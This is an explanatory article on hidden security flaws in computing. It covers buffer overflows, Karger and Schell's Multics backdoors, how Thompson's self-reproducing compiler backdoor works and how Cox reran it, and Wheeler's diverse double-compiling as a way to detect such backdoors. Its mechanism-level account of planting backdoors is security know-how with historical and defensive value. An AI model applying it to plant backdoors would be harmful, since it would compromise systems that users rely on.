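# Hidden security failures in computing, from Thompson's compiler backdoor to AI models

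## What does it mean to trust a computer system?

A hidden security failure is a weakness or secret function in a computer system that the people who build, review and use the system do not notice, sometimes for years. Many begin as programming mistakes. Attackers plant some, and others result from design decisions made for unrelated and often sensible reasons. These failures matter because almost nobody who relies on a computer can check it. A bank customer, a nurse or an air traffic controller trusts that the machine does what it should, and even the engineers who built it take most of it on trust.

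Security engineers use the word "trust" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as a feeling of certainty, sometimes based on inconclusive evidence, that a system will not fail, or that it does what its specification promises and nothing unwanted besides. A *trusted* component is one that must work flawlessly for the whole system to stay secure, so the term describes the component's role rather than its quality. A *trustworthy* system deserves trust because someone can convincingly validate its behaviour, for instance by formal analysis or by reading the code. Components with hidden failures are very often trusted without being trustworthy.

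### One program, from its text to the processor

Take a cash machine that reads a secret number (a PIN) from the customer's card and compares it with the number the customer keys in. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, use a simplified machine of this kind as an illustration. Its central line might read:

`if card PIN = keyed PIN, then allow withdrawals`

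This line is source code, the text of a program as people write and read it. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a compiler, which is itself a program, has to translate it into a binary, the machine-readable form. The textbook chapter Dive into Systems' *Introduction* describes compilers translating C first into assembly, a human-readable version of the machine's instructions, and then into binary machine code. The line above would become a handful of instructions that fetch each number, compare the two, and jump to the refusal message if they differ.

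The binary then sits in a file until the operating system, the software that manages the hardware and runs other programs, starts it. The operating system copies the machine code into memory and points the processor at its first instruction, as cpu.land's *the basics* explains. The processor then carries out one instruction after another, moving and comparing numbers without any information about banks or customers.

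Even if the programmer wrote the line correctly, the machine can still pay the wrong person. A faulty compiler might leave out the comparison. The operating system might let another program alter the stored PIN just before the check. A defective processor might treat two different numbers as equal. None of these faults appears in the PIN program's source code, so the programmer will not find them by rereading it.

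LMU's *Computer System Organization* describes a computer as a series of layers, each of which either uses the services of the layer directly below it or is physically made of parts from that layer. Each layer therefore depends on the layers below it, but not on those above. A mistake in the PIN program endangers the cash machine's customers, while a mistake in the operating system endangers every program that runs on it. This makes security laborious to assess because, according to *Reflections on operating in hostile environments*, judging one component requires judging every component whose services it uses. Engineers call the set of parts that enforce the security rules, including hardware, the trusted computing base, and keeping it small reduces how much they have to check.

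The compiler is easy to overlook because it does its work before the machine reaches a customer, but it produces every instruction in the binary. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how a compiler could insert a backdoor that does not appear in the compiler's own source code.

### Vulnerabilities and the words around them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. Because this definition depends on the owner's rules, the same feature can be a vulnerability in one place and harmless in another. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of letting users install their own programs, which looks like a flaw on an air traffic control system but would seem absurd to ban on a personal computer. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects eighteen definitions of *vulnerability* from official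 documents, and most of them cover weak procedures as well as weak code. A bank clerk who hands out replacement cards without checking identity would count as a vulnerability.

The *buffer overflow* is a classic software vulnerability. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data of a certain size. Suppose a cash machine reserves four places for the PIN a customer types, and the next four places in memory hold the PIN from the card. The programming language does not check lengths automatically, and the programmer forgets to limit the input. A thief with a stolen card types 12341234. The first four digits fill the buffer, and the other four replace the card's PIN. The program compares 1234 with 1234 and allows the withdrawal. In worse cases, the extra data overwrites the address of the instruction that the processor will go to next, and the attacker can make it run their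 own instructions.

A *patch* is a change that repairs a fault in software. Here the developer would add a line that rejects any entry longer than four digits, recompile the program and send the new binary to every cash machine. The thief can still attack machines that miss the update, and may even learn about the flaw by studying the patch.

A flaw that the developers do not yet know about is called a *zero-day*, because they have had no days to fix it. If the thief found the eight-digit trick before the manufacturer did, the thief has a zero-day. Some writers use the word for any flaw without a patch. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reporting, avoids the term in its guidance and refers to newly discovered vulnerabilities that have no patch.

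A *backdoor* is a hidden way in, or a hidden behaviour, that somebody put there on purpose. Older texts say "trap door". The cash machine needs only a small addition:

`if card PIN = keyed PIN, or keyed PIN = 9999, then allow withdrawals`

Now 9999 opens any account. Landwehr and colleagues, who give this example, point out that a customer would never spot such a line but a reviewer would at once, so a malicious programmer would have to take further steps to hide it.

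A reviewer outside the company can see the line only if they can get the source code. *Open source* software, such as the Linux operating system, is published under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute its source code, though this doesn't mean that anyone has inspected it. Buyers of closed software usually receive only the binary. Landwehr and colleagues add that a buyer who does get the source code is unlikely to have the resources to search it for malicious code.

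*Fuzzing* checks software with a testing program instead of a person reading the code. The program feeds the software masses of random input and records what goes wrong. For the cash machine, it might enter millions of random strings of random length. Eventually a string of two hundred digits would run far past the buffer, overwrite something essential and crash the software, and the tester would know where to look. Random four-digit entries would also trigger the 9999 backdoor once in ten thousand tries on average, often enough for a fuzzer to hit it. But the machine would then offer to pay out instead of crashing, and a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would record a normal transaction.

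### Programs that nobody writes

A language model, one kind of AI model, is a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The formula contains adjustable numbers, often many billions, called *weights*, which start at random values. During *training*, a program feeds in some text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss *L*. For each weight *w*, the program calculates how *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. After many such steps over enormous quantities of text, the program saves the weights in a file, which ordinary software loads and runs. Engineers write the training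 program and choose the data, much as programmers write source code and give it to a compiler. But no line of text accounts for a particular weight the way a line of source code accounts for a few instructions in a binary.

### Accidents, planted flaws and side effects

The eight-digit trick and the 9999 backdoor both let a thief empty a stranger's account, but they came about in different ways. Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory made that difference the first principle of their classification. Earlier projects had sorted flaws mainly by technical type. One of them, the Protection Analysis project of the 1970s, recorded more than 100 errors in six operating systems but never published the database, which no longer exists. Landwehr and colleagues gathered 50 flaws from scattered published reports and classified each by how, when and where it had entered the system.

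On the question of how, they separate three groups:

- **Accidents.** Nobody wanted the flaw or chose the thing that caused it. The missing length check is one. This group holds 32 of the 50 cases, and the largest set within it, ten cases, consists of programs that failed to check their input properly.
- **Planted flaws.** Somebody put the flaw there to do harm or to gain access. The group has ten cases, among them viruses, Thompson's compiler and a "time bomb", code that lies dormant until a set moment.
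- **Harmful results of a choice made for another purpose.** Somebody deliberately built a feature, and the feature also opened a hole. Suppose the cash machine's engineers add a service menu so that a technician can repair it on site, and a thief finds the menu. Eight of the 50 cases belong here.

The numbers describe only this collection, not computing at large. Landwehr and colleagues selected cases that others had already made public, and they warn against generalising from them. What belongs in the planted group is also disputed. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats an objection by another researcher, Howard, that a virus is not itself a flaw and that the real flaw is whatever defect let the virus in. Seven of the ten planted cases are programs that copy themselves, so accepting the objection would shrink the group considerably.

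The division is useful because the remedies differ. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them. Landwehr and colleagues expect those measures to help much less against a malicious programmer who knows how the reviewers work. For that case they suggest more careful hiring and more penetration testing, in which friendly experts attack the system. When the flaw is a side effect, the code may follow its specification exactly, so the reviewer would have to question the specification.

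Real cases are harder to sort than the list suggests. Landwehr and colleagues concede that intention is hard to characterise, but they think people can usually tell malice from accident, because hardly anyone writes a Trojan horse (a program that looks useful and hides another function) by mistake. That argument is persuasive for a large piece of hostile code but much less so for a small omission. The code looks the same whether a programmer left out a length check because they were tired or because they planned to exploit the omission later, and only evidence about the programmer could show which.

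The line between accidents and side effects is also blurred. A "covert channel" is a path that leaks information in a way the designers never intended. For example, one program might signal to another by making a shared computer run faster or slower. Landwehr and colleagues admit that such a channel should perhaps count as an accident. They class it with the deliberate but non-malicious flaws because it tends to arise from resource sharing, which the designers did want.

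### Why deliberate choices have results that nobody planned

Side effects of this kind are much older than computers. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), an essay on why people who act with a clear aim so often produce results they did not foresee. He noted that these results need not be bad. Merton named five sources of them, and examples of the first three are easy to find in the history of computer security.

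*Ignorance* comes first. People act on partial knowledge, partly because some things can't be known at the time and partly because finding out takes time and effort they need elsewhere. Landwehr and colleagues describe an early operating system whose supervisor program, which had full control of the machine, ran some code stored in an ordinary user's section of memory. Any user who altered that code could have gained the supervisor's powers. Assuming the designers did not see this when they chose the design, it is a plain case of ignorance.

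*Error* is a mistake in judging the situation or in carrying out the plan. Merton thought it often comes from habit, when people assume that what worked before will work again. One version of an operating system from the computer maker DEC passed an evaluation at level C2 of the US government's security criteria. A later release, which that evaluation did not cover, introduced a new flaw, although its developers worked in a controlled environment and, in the judgement of Landwehr and colleagues, with the best of intentions.

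Merton's third source is the *imperious immediacy of interest*, in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else may follow. For example, security might require that nobody ever modify a program at the site where it runs. But a broken system costs money every hour, and if repairs take too long, pressure grows to let technicians reprogram it there. Landwehr and colleagues observe that facilities for doing so can become built-in loopholes, and they connect one of the flaws behind the "Internet worm", a self-copying program that spread in 1988, with this kind of pressure.

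The fourth source, *basic values*, covers people who act because their principles require it and so do not weigh the consequences. Merton's example came from Max Weber's work on Protestantism, in which a religious duty to work hard and live frugally produced wealth, which then made people less frugal. The fifth is the *prediction that changes behaviour*. People respond to a public forecast, and their response can make it false. Merton suggested that Karl Marx's prediction of ever-growing misery among workers helped to spread organised labour, which slowed the process Marx had predicted.

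Merton's title uses the word "unanticipated", which later writers, and Merton himself, often replaced with "unintended". Every unanticipated result is unintended, but people can also foresee results they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes a strong drug expects side effects but does not want them. An engineer who adds a service menu to a cash machine may know that a thief could find it and decide that quick repairs are worth the risk. Calling the later theft an "unintended consequence" is accurate, but it makes the engineer's decision to accept that risk sound like bad luck.

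A flaw can also begin as an unforeseen risk and become a known one, while remaining unintended. By the time people recognised the danger of keeping supervisor code in user memory in the early operating system, too much other software depended on the arrangement. Removing it would have caused major incompatibilities, so the flaw stayed.

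## How can a compiler hide a backdoor that its source code does not show?

A compiler's binary can contain a backdoor that does not appear in its source code, because the older compiler binary used to compile that source can insert one. Two US Air Force officers described an attack of this kind in 1974. Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, built a working version within about a year. People now call it the trusting-trust attack, after the lecture in which he explained it.

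### The Air Force's backdoors in Multics

The officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, were evaluating Multics, an operating system developed at MIT that let many people share one large computer. The Pentagon wanted to put users with different security clearances on the same machine. As Karger and Schell recall in *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 paper that reprints their original report, the manufacturer Honeywell had turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system's security, saying that Multics was already secure enough. The evaluation was meant to produce evidence that Multics was not secure enough.

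They bought ordinary computer time on MIT's machine, found flaws that gave them control of the system, and used that control to plant a backdoor. Attackers do this because a backdoor preserves their access even if the maintainers later find and fix the original flaw.

The backdoor was in the binary of a small supervisor routine called `check$device_name`. Programs passed the routine three arguments, the last of which was a place for an error code. Just before the routine would normally have finished, the added instructions compared the 72 bits of memory right after the error code with a secret value. If they matched, the routine copied one word of memory from any address to any other, with the supervisor's full powers. By doing this repeatedly, the caller could read or change anything on the machine. If the bits did not match, the routine finished as usual. There are 2^72 possible values,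 about 4.7 × 10^21, so a tester trying a million a second would need about 150 million years to try them all.

Karger and Schell changed only the binary, so the change did not appear in the source code. They altered every copy in MIT's library and reset the file dates, which staff regularly checked for unauthorised changes. MIT's normal procedure for producing a new system tape then installed the altered binary for them.

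Anyone who recompiled the routine from its source code would remove the backdoor, because a clean binary would replace the altered one. Karger and Schell had first put this backdoor in a different routine, but moved it when they noticed that MIT was about to modify and recompile that routine. After a briefing in the spring of 1973, Honeywell removed the relocated backdoor by recompiling `check$device_name`, so that no other site would receive the altered version.

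Another of their backdoors did reach customers. Karger and Schell planted it in the development system at MIT for Honeywell's newer machine, the 6180, and then confirmed that Honeywell had shipped it to the Pentagon. They had deliberately made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, writing that the software sent to all 6180 sites contained "a change which could have included a trap door". Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, when it returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer.

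This is good evidence that a manufacturer can distribute a backdoor to its customers without noticing. It is weaker evidence about how long a hostile backdoor would go undetected. The auditors were looking unusually hard, and they caught a small malfunction that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

The natural defence against altered binaries is to recompile everything from source code, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code for that reason. In their report, Karger and Schell described, but did not build, an attack that would defeat this defence too. Most of the Multics supervisor was written in a language called PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler's binary so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the supervisor, and inserted the same alteration whenever it compiled the compiler. Recompiling the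 whole system would then restore the backdoor instead of removing it. Karger and Schell estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as their others, because the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the compiler's design, but they considered that a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence service.

### Thompson's three steps

Thompson took the idea from that report, but he had lost track of it by October 1983, when he gave his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. In the version printed in August 1984, he credited an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers to help identify it. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a later reprint.

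Thompson builds the attack in three steps. They are easiest to follow alongside Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). Cox retells them with shorter examples and then runs Thompson's original code.

The opening step is a program that prints its own source code, which programmers now call a *quine*. This is harder than it sounds. To print its text, a program has to contain that text. But the text includes the part that does the containing, so it seems that the program must hold a copy of itself, which holds another copy, and so on forever. The way out is to store one piece of text and use it twice. The same trick works in English:

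> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. Cox's example in the programming language Go does the same in five lines. It stores most of the program's text in a variable and prints the variable twice, adding quotation marks around the second copy. Thompson pointed out that such a program can also contain any amount of unrelated material, which it copies along with the rest. That material can include a backdoor.

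The next step has nothing to do with attacks. The C compiler was itself written in C, and C programmers write `\n` when they want to start a new line of text. The compiler has to turn those two characters into the number that stands for a new line, which is 10. The code that does this looks roughly as follows:

`if(c == 'n') c = '\n';`

This code produces a new line if the character after the backslash is an n, but the number 10 appears nowhere in it. It defines `\n` in terms of `\n`, which works only because the compiler binary that translates it already contains the number. No such binary exists at first, so a programmer has to write `c = 10`, compile the compiler and install the result. The programmer can then change the source code to the circular version. From then on, each compiler binary passes the 10 to the next, although the number no longer appears in any source file.

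Thompson's example was the vertical tab, `\v`, whose character code is 11. That number can be removed from the compiler's source code and still persist in each new binary, because each one is compiled by the one before it. Thompson described this process as the nearest thing to a "learning" program he had seen. A programmer could pass on a backdoor in the same way.

Thompson's attack adds two pieces of code to the compiler. The first checks whether the program being compiled is `login`, the Unix program that asks users for their passwords. If so, it inserts code that also accepts a secret password for any account. On its own, this piece would soon be found, because anyone who glanced through the compiler's source code would see it. The second piece therefore checks whether the program being compiled is the compiler itself, and if so inserts both pieces. It needs the self-printing trick to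 copy its own text.

Thompson compiles the altered source code once, installs the binary as the official compiler, and deletes his additions from the source. Anyone who then rebuilds the compiler from the clean source gets another backdoored compiler, which produces a backdoored `login`.

### Running the original code

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox, a leading developer of Go, asked that September, and Thompson sent him 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, last modified on 19 June 1975. Cox (2023), in *trusting trust code*, explains that by then a copy had been public for several months in an online archive of old Unix tapes, where no one had noticed it.

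The code attaches itself to the part of the compiler that reads in the source text, line by line, before any translation takes place. It compares each line with a few fixed pieces of text. In `login`, it looks for this one:

`namep = crypt(pwbuf);`

The line encrypts the password the user typed so that `login` can compare it with the encrypted password on file. The backdoor adds code to the end of the line. If the user typed `codenih`, the added code changes two of `login`'s variables so that the instructions after it accept the password. The backdoor makes this edit only in memory, so the file on disk doesn't change, and the compiler translates text that differs from what the programmer can see.

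To reproduce itself, the code looks for three lines in the compiler's source file. The first, `av[4] = "-P";`, is unusual enough to identify the file. The second, `while(getline()) {`, starts the loop that reads the input. Many other programs might contain that line, so the code acts on it only if it has already found the first. It then inserts an instruction there to run the line-by-line check. The third line writes out the finished text, and the code inserts an instruction there to add the entire backdoor to the end of the file. The backdoor contains its own text as a long list of numbers, one for each character, which Thompson's script generates. It prints that text once in readable form and once as numbers, much as the English sentence above appears once plain and once in quotation marks.

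The compiler had an option that displayed the text after this early stage, which would have revealed the inserted lines. He therefore made the backdoor do nothing when someone used that option.

Cox ran the code on a simulator of the Sixth Edition of Unix, which dates from the same period, and compared the resulting compilers.

| Compiler used | Source code compiled | Size of the resulting compiler |
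|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | With Thompson's additions | 12,918 bytes |
| Backdoored | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

In the last row, the source code is clean, but the binary is still 2,194 bytes too large. It differed from the earlier backdoored binary in six bytes, only because each binary contained the name of its source file. After another round of compiling, the two were identical. Cox then installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean source code, and used the password `codenih` to log in as root, the account that controls the whole machine.

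Cox was surprised by how small Thompson's backdoor was. He had always imagined that the attack would need to recognise patterns deep inside the compiler. Karger and Schell's cost estimate assumed the same, and Ritchie's *Joy of reproduction* (1982) described the considerable labour involved in producing a working example. Thompson avoided most of that difficulty by intervening while the compiler was still reading text. The method does not depend on the simplicity of 1970s software. Cox wrote a version for the modern Go compiler that tampers with programs that print "hello, world", and it too survived a rebuild from clean source code.

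### How the backdoor reached another group

Thompson's experiment went beyond his own machine. In his message to an online discussion group a year before the lecture, Ritchie mentioned that they had installed the backdoor on another system at Bell Labs, where it lasted for several months. Cox compared the many later accounts and concluded that the recipients were the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), which developed a version of Unix within the company. Some retellings, including *“Unix Support Group” event* from the software foundation CNCF, name a different group, which Cox considers a mistake.

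The victims installed Thompson's backdoor themselves, so he did not have to break in. "I got somebody to steal it from me", he told the audience in 2023. His former colleague Doug McIlroy remembered that someone at PWB had noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and taken it. The PWB programmers were curious about the research group's software and had good reason to trust its quality. PWB's John Mashey wrote in a reply to Cox on Mastodon that his group picked up unreleased software from Thompson's department all the time.

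In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a message to a mailing list on Unix history, Thompson (2021) recalled that the compiler then grew by one byte when PWB recompiled it, and by another when they did it again. A bug in his code added an extra zero to the backdoor's stored text every time it reproduced. Cox points out that binaries on this system always had an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time, rather than one byte each time. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, and the code Cox published is a corrected one.

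Accounts differ on what happened next. Thompson believes that PWB experimented with the compiler until the backdoor could no longer reproduce, perhaps without ever realising what they had. Linderman (2021), replying in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, remembers a colleague, Larry Wehr, listing the subroutine names in the binary and finding one that was not in the source code. According to Ritchie, the backdoor disappeared when someone copied in a binary from another system. In *Trusting Trust*, a set of second-hand online notes, thaliaarchi writes that PWB accidentally stopped the backdoor from reproducing by recompiling the compiler from assembly code.

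These are recollections, some from more than forty years after the event. Ritchie's is by far the earliest, so it probably deserves the most weight on how the backdoor ended, although he does not mention the growing file. Linderman's story is also plausible, because the published code contains separately named subroutines that such a listing would reveal. Whichever version is right, the growth of the binary apparently drew PWB's attention, as the odd error had at General Motors, and neither discovery began with somebody reading the source code.

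Some retellings exaggerate how well the backdoor was hidden. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, wrote that the victims never noticed anything even when they disassembled the binaries, because the compiler had also rigged the disassembler, the tool that turns a binary back into instructions a person can read. Thompson's lecture doesn't mention this trick, and the published code targets only `login` and the compiler. An attacker could try it, and lecture notes from NYU point out that disassembly reveals the attack only if the disassembler is itself clean. But as far as anyone has shown, PWB's disassembler was clean, so anyone who looked at the binary closely enough could have seen the backdoor.

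Cox rejects a rumour that the backdoor escaped from Bell Labs. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, repeats two reports that the altered `login` reached the research company BBN, and that someone used it at least once to log in over the network as "kt". Thompson told Cox that the program could not have reached BBN. The code doesn't match the reports either, since it accepts a secret password for existing accounts and does not create a user called "kt".

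The argument from the code is not quite conclusive, because BBN might have had an account with that name and the version PWB ran no longer exists. The stronger evidence against the rumour is that it comes from unnamed sources, while all the accounts of PWB's compiler that Cox collected agree that the compiler went no further. Ritchie had also promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix ever contained the backdoor. He added that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was acquiring Unix around that time, and that the temptation had been considerable.

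### Can people trust only the code they wrote?

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would protect anyone from using untrusted code.

Thompson's demonstration showed that clean source code does not guarantee a clean binary. A reviewer could have read every line of source code for the compiler and `login` on Cox's simulated machine, correctly judged both to be clean, and still have been running a backdoor.

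The sentence about creating code oneself claims much more, and taken literally it sets a standard nobody can meet. Someone who writes their own compiler still needs another program to translate it. Thompson says he could instead have attacked the assembler, the loader (which puts programs into memory) or the microcode (a layer of instructions inside the processor), and that such a backdoor is harder to detect the lower the layer. To "totally" create their code, a programmer would therefore have to build the computer too.

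Even then the result might not deserve trust, because people make mistakes in their own code. Thompson was one of the most capable programmers alive and had every reason to be careful, yet the backdoor he wrote contained a bug that he did not notice and that made its victims suspicious.

Other people's code can still be checked. The demonstration shows that reading the source code is not enough, but it shows much less about the limits of examining binaries. Anyone at PWB with a clean copy of the compiler could have compared the two and asked why theirs was a fifth larger. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* develops this kind of comparison into a systematic test that uses a second, independent compiler.

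Cox describes a different approach, which the Go project uses. Go's compiler is now written in Go, but no version has to compile itself. Each one can be built with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to version 1.4, the last one written in C. Anyone can start from there and reproduce the current binaries. A backdoor could still hide in the C compiler used to build version 1.4, but the builder can choose which C compiler to use, and an attacker would have to have anticipated the choice.

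The subtitle of the printed lecture gives a milder version of the moral, that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software". This is closer to how most people behave. But PWB had good reasons to trust Thompson's group, and still received a backdoored compiler from it. The Multics case is a bigger problem for this view, because MIT's developers and Honeywell were honest, and Karger and Schell still broke into the machine the developers used. Customers who trust a program's developers are also trusting that nobody else has had access to the developers' computers.

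### What happens when the source text changes

A common objection to Thompson's attack is that it is fragile. The code Cox published depends on a few exact lines, and programmers often rewrite code.

An ordinary edit to source code can disable or remove the backdoor, even if nobody suspects it exists. If someone tidies up `login` and renames the variable `namep`, the backdoored compiler no longer finds the line it searches for, so it translates `login` correctly and the secret password stops working. The compiler itself remains infected. But if someone rewrites `av[4] = "-P";` in the compiler's own source code, the next compiler built from it is clean. No source file contains a copy of the backdoor, so it is then gone unless somebody plants it again or goes back to an old binary.

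Thompson's code is direct evidence of this fragility, because it does not work on the Fifth Edition of Unix, released in June 1974. Cox explains that the stage of that edition's compiler containing the backdoor ignored any file that did not begin with `#`. The compiler's own source file did not begin with that character, so the backdoor could never have copied itself into the next compiler.

An attacker could write a looser test. Thompson's code already ignores tabs at the start of a line, so a change of indentation would not defeat it. But a looser test could also match the wrong program. If the backdoor had reacted to every `while(getline()) {`, it would have inserted instructions into innocent programs, some of which would then have failed to compile, leading their authors to investigate. No test can be perfect, because it is mathematically impossible for a procedure to decide, for every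 possible program, whether it does the same job as a given one.

Still, the attacker's test only has to work until the attacker can next update it, and some parts of a program change much less often than others. Cox's version for Go looks for the opening line of a function that other parts of the compiler rely on, so programmers have a reason to leave that line alone. But it also depends on a line inside the function that they could change at any time.

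The objection is strongest against a backdoor that its author has planted and abandoned. Karger and Schell, who were watching the development of Multics from inside the system, saw that a new release would wipe out their backdoor and moved it to another routine just before the release went in. Someone who can log in as root on the machine where people build a compiler could similarly adapt Thompson's backdoor to each new version of the source code. But every visit would give the maintainers another chance to notice an altered date, an extra subroutine or a file that is slightly too big.

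## Can a backdoored compiler be detected?

Diverse double-compiling tests whether a compiler's binary hides a backdoor, without anyone having to read the binary. It requires the compiler's source code and a second, independent compiler. Henry Spencer, a programmer, sketched the idea in a 1998 mailing-list post. Wheeler (2010) named the method and reported its first public trial in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which first appeared in 2005. His 2009 dissertation added a formal proof and trials on three more compilers.

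### Compiling the same source code twice

Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its published source code s, and the independent compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers say that they produced A by having the compiler compile its own source code. The test then has four steps:

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B1.
3. Compile s again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
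4. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

B1 will not match A, because T chooses machine instructions differently and might even produce code for a different kind of processor. But A and B1 should behave the same way, since both are supposed to be translations of s. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the result of 2+2. Two C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. In step 3 the program is a compiler and its output is another binary, so B1 should produce exactly the same file as A.

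People often miss at first that the comparison comes after the second round of compiling. When Schneier described the method on his blog in 2006, several commenters objected that two compilers would never choose the same instructions. One withdrew the objection after another reader explained when the comparison happens. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* also corrects a sentence in the 2005 paper that wrongly requires B1 to match as well, an error that may have added to the confusion.

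Thompson's compiler is a convenient worked example because Cox measured both a clean and a backdoored copy. Suppose an independent C compiler, T, had been available for the same machine.

| | If A is clean | If A is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Step 1: A compiles s | 10,724 bytes, identical to A | 12,918 bytes, identical to A |
| Step 2: T compiles s | B1, a clean compiler | B1, a clean compiler |
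| Step 3: B1 compiles s | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Step 4: B2 against A | Identical | Different |

The backdoored compiler passes step 1 because the backdoor is designed to reproduce itself. But A is not used in steps 2 and 3. T contains no code for recognising Thompson's compiler, so B1 is clean, and B2 is smaller than A. An investigator can then examine the bytes that differ between A and B2.

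Step 1 is still worth doing. Wheeler compares it to the control in an experiment, because if A cannot reproduce itself by the process its makers describe, a more complicated process has no chance of reproducing it. The tester must find out why A failed before trying the more complicated process.

Cox describes a version that compares B2 with the output of step 1 instead of with A. Schneier compiles s once more, using the output of step 1, and compares the result with B2. Both versions detect any backdoor that copies itself into the next compiler. They would miss a cruder one that tampers with `login` but compiles the compiler correctly, because the output of step 1 would then be clean although A is not. Comparing B2 directly with A detects that backdoor too.

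Many compilers are built by an older version of themselves or by a different compiler. Wheeler calls this earlier compiler the parent. The dissertation extends the test to these cases by using T to compile the parent's source code, then using the result to compile s. Anyone who wants to rule out malicious code then has to read the parent's source code too.

### What a match proves

The argument behind the test is short. If T translates s faithfully, B1 does exactly what s specifies. If the compiler that s specifies also translates s faithfully, then B2 does exactly what s specifies as well. And if A is the same as B2, bit for bit, so does A. Wheeler wrote this out in formal logic, had a theorem-proving program find the proof, and had a separate program check every step. Anyone who doubts the conclusion therefore has to doubt one of the assumptions:

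- **T compiles s correctly.** It must support every language feature that s uses, including unofficial extensions. T can be slow and full of bugs. It can even contain backdoors, as long as none of them changes what it does with s.
- **The compiler described by s can compile s.** It may fail on other programs.
- **The test itself is sound.** The tester has genuine copies of A and s, and the computer and the comparison program do their jobs.

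A clean compiler can still fail the test. Wheeler needs further conditions to guarantee that it passes: the compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, the settings and libraries must match those of the original build, and A must have come from the process its makers describe. A mismatch shows that at least one condition on the combined list is false, which might be because of a backdoor or a missing setting.

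A program used to check another may miss mistakes that both share. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two compilers could likewise share a mistake. Wheeler replies that the test uses only one set of inputs, the compilers' source code, and that it looks for deliberate tampering. Two teams may make the same mistake on a difficult part of a specification, but they are very unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by chance. His argument seems right about coincidence, but it does not help if one attacker has tampered with both compilers.

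### What happened when Wheeler tried it

Wheeler began with tcc, a small C compiler, and used the much larger GCC as T. The binaries did not match. After a long search he found two causes, neither of them malicious. The first was a bug in how tcc compiled part of its own source code, a check that picks the three-byte form of certain processor instructions over the six-byte form where possible. As a result, a tcc built by GCC used the short instructions, while a tcc built by tcc used the long ones, which worked just as well. The second cause was a number that needed ten bytes but was stored in twelve, so the two spare bytes held whatever was already in memory. Wheeler worked around both faults, and the binaries then matched exactly.

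He next tested two small Lisp compilers that a researcher named Goerigk had written to study Thompson's attack. One was clean, and the other contained a self-reproducing backdoor. Either one could compile the clean source code into a copy of itself. Diverse double-compiling produced a binary that matched the clean compiler but not the backdoored one, and a listing of the differences showed code that searched for a `login` program.

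The last trial tested GCC's C compiler, with an Intel compiler as T. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher had first tried to reproduce the GCC binary shipped with Fedora, a Linux-based operating system. He failed, even with help from a developer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because nobody had recorded everything that went into the build. Wheeler instead built a new binary from GCC 3.0.4, an old version, after the Intel compiler had failed to compile three newer ones.

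Even then the results differed. According to GCC's documentation, its build process recompiled everything at each stage, but the process copied one library from the previous stage because the file's timestamp made it look current. As a result, the finished compiler contained code generated by two different compilers. Once Wheeler forced the library to be rebuilt, the results matched exactly.

These trials are good evidence that the method works on an industrial-sized compiler and detects very small differences. They are weaker evidence that it would catch an attacker, because the only backdoored compiler among the four was a small one built for research, and Wheeler knew about its backdoor in advance. The GCC trial is no evidence about whether the copies of GCC that people were using had backdoors, since Wheeler had made the tested copy himself.

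### Getting the same binary every time

Most of Wheeler's trouble came from builds that did not give the same result twice. In a reproducible build, the same source code and tools always produce the same binary, bit for bit. Without reproducible builds, a tester who finds a mismatch between two binaries can't tell whether it comes from a backdoor or from harmless variation in the build.

Compiling the same source code twice can produce different binaries, because compilers and build programs store details of their surroundings in the binary. Cox lists the file name, the time, the current directory and the name of the user among the common causes. The file name accounted for the six-byte difference between his two backdoored compilers. Wheeler found that GCC's binary contained the full path of his working directory, `/home/dwheeler/thesis/work`, so anyone repeating the build had to use the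 same path. Part of tcc came in an archive format that recorded the time of compilation. Wheeler avoided this difference by comparing the files before a trusted program packed them into the archive.

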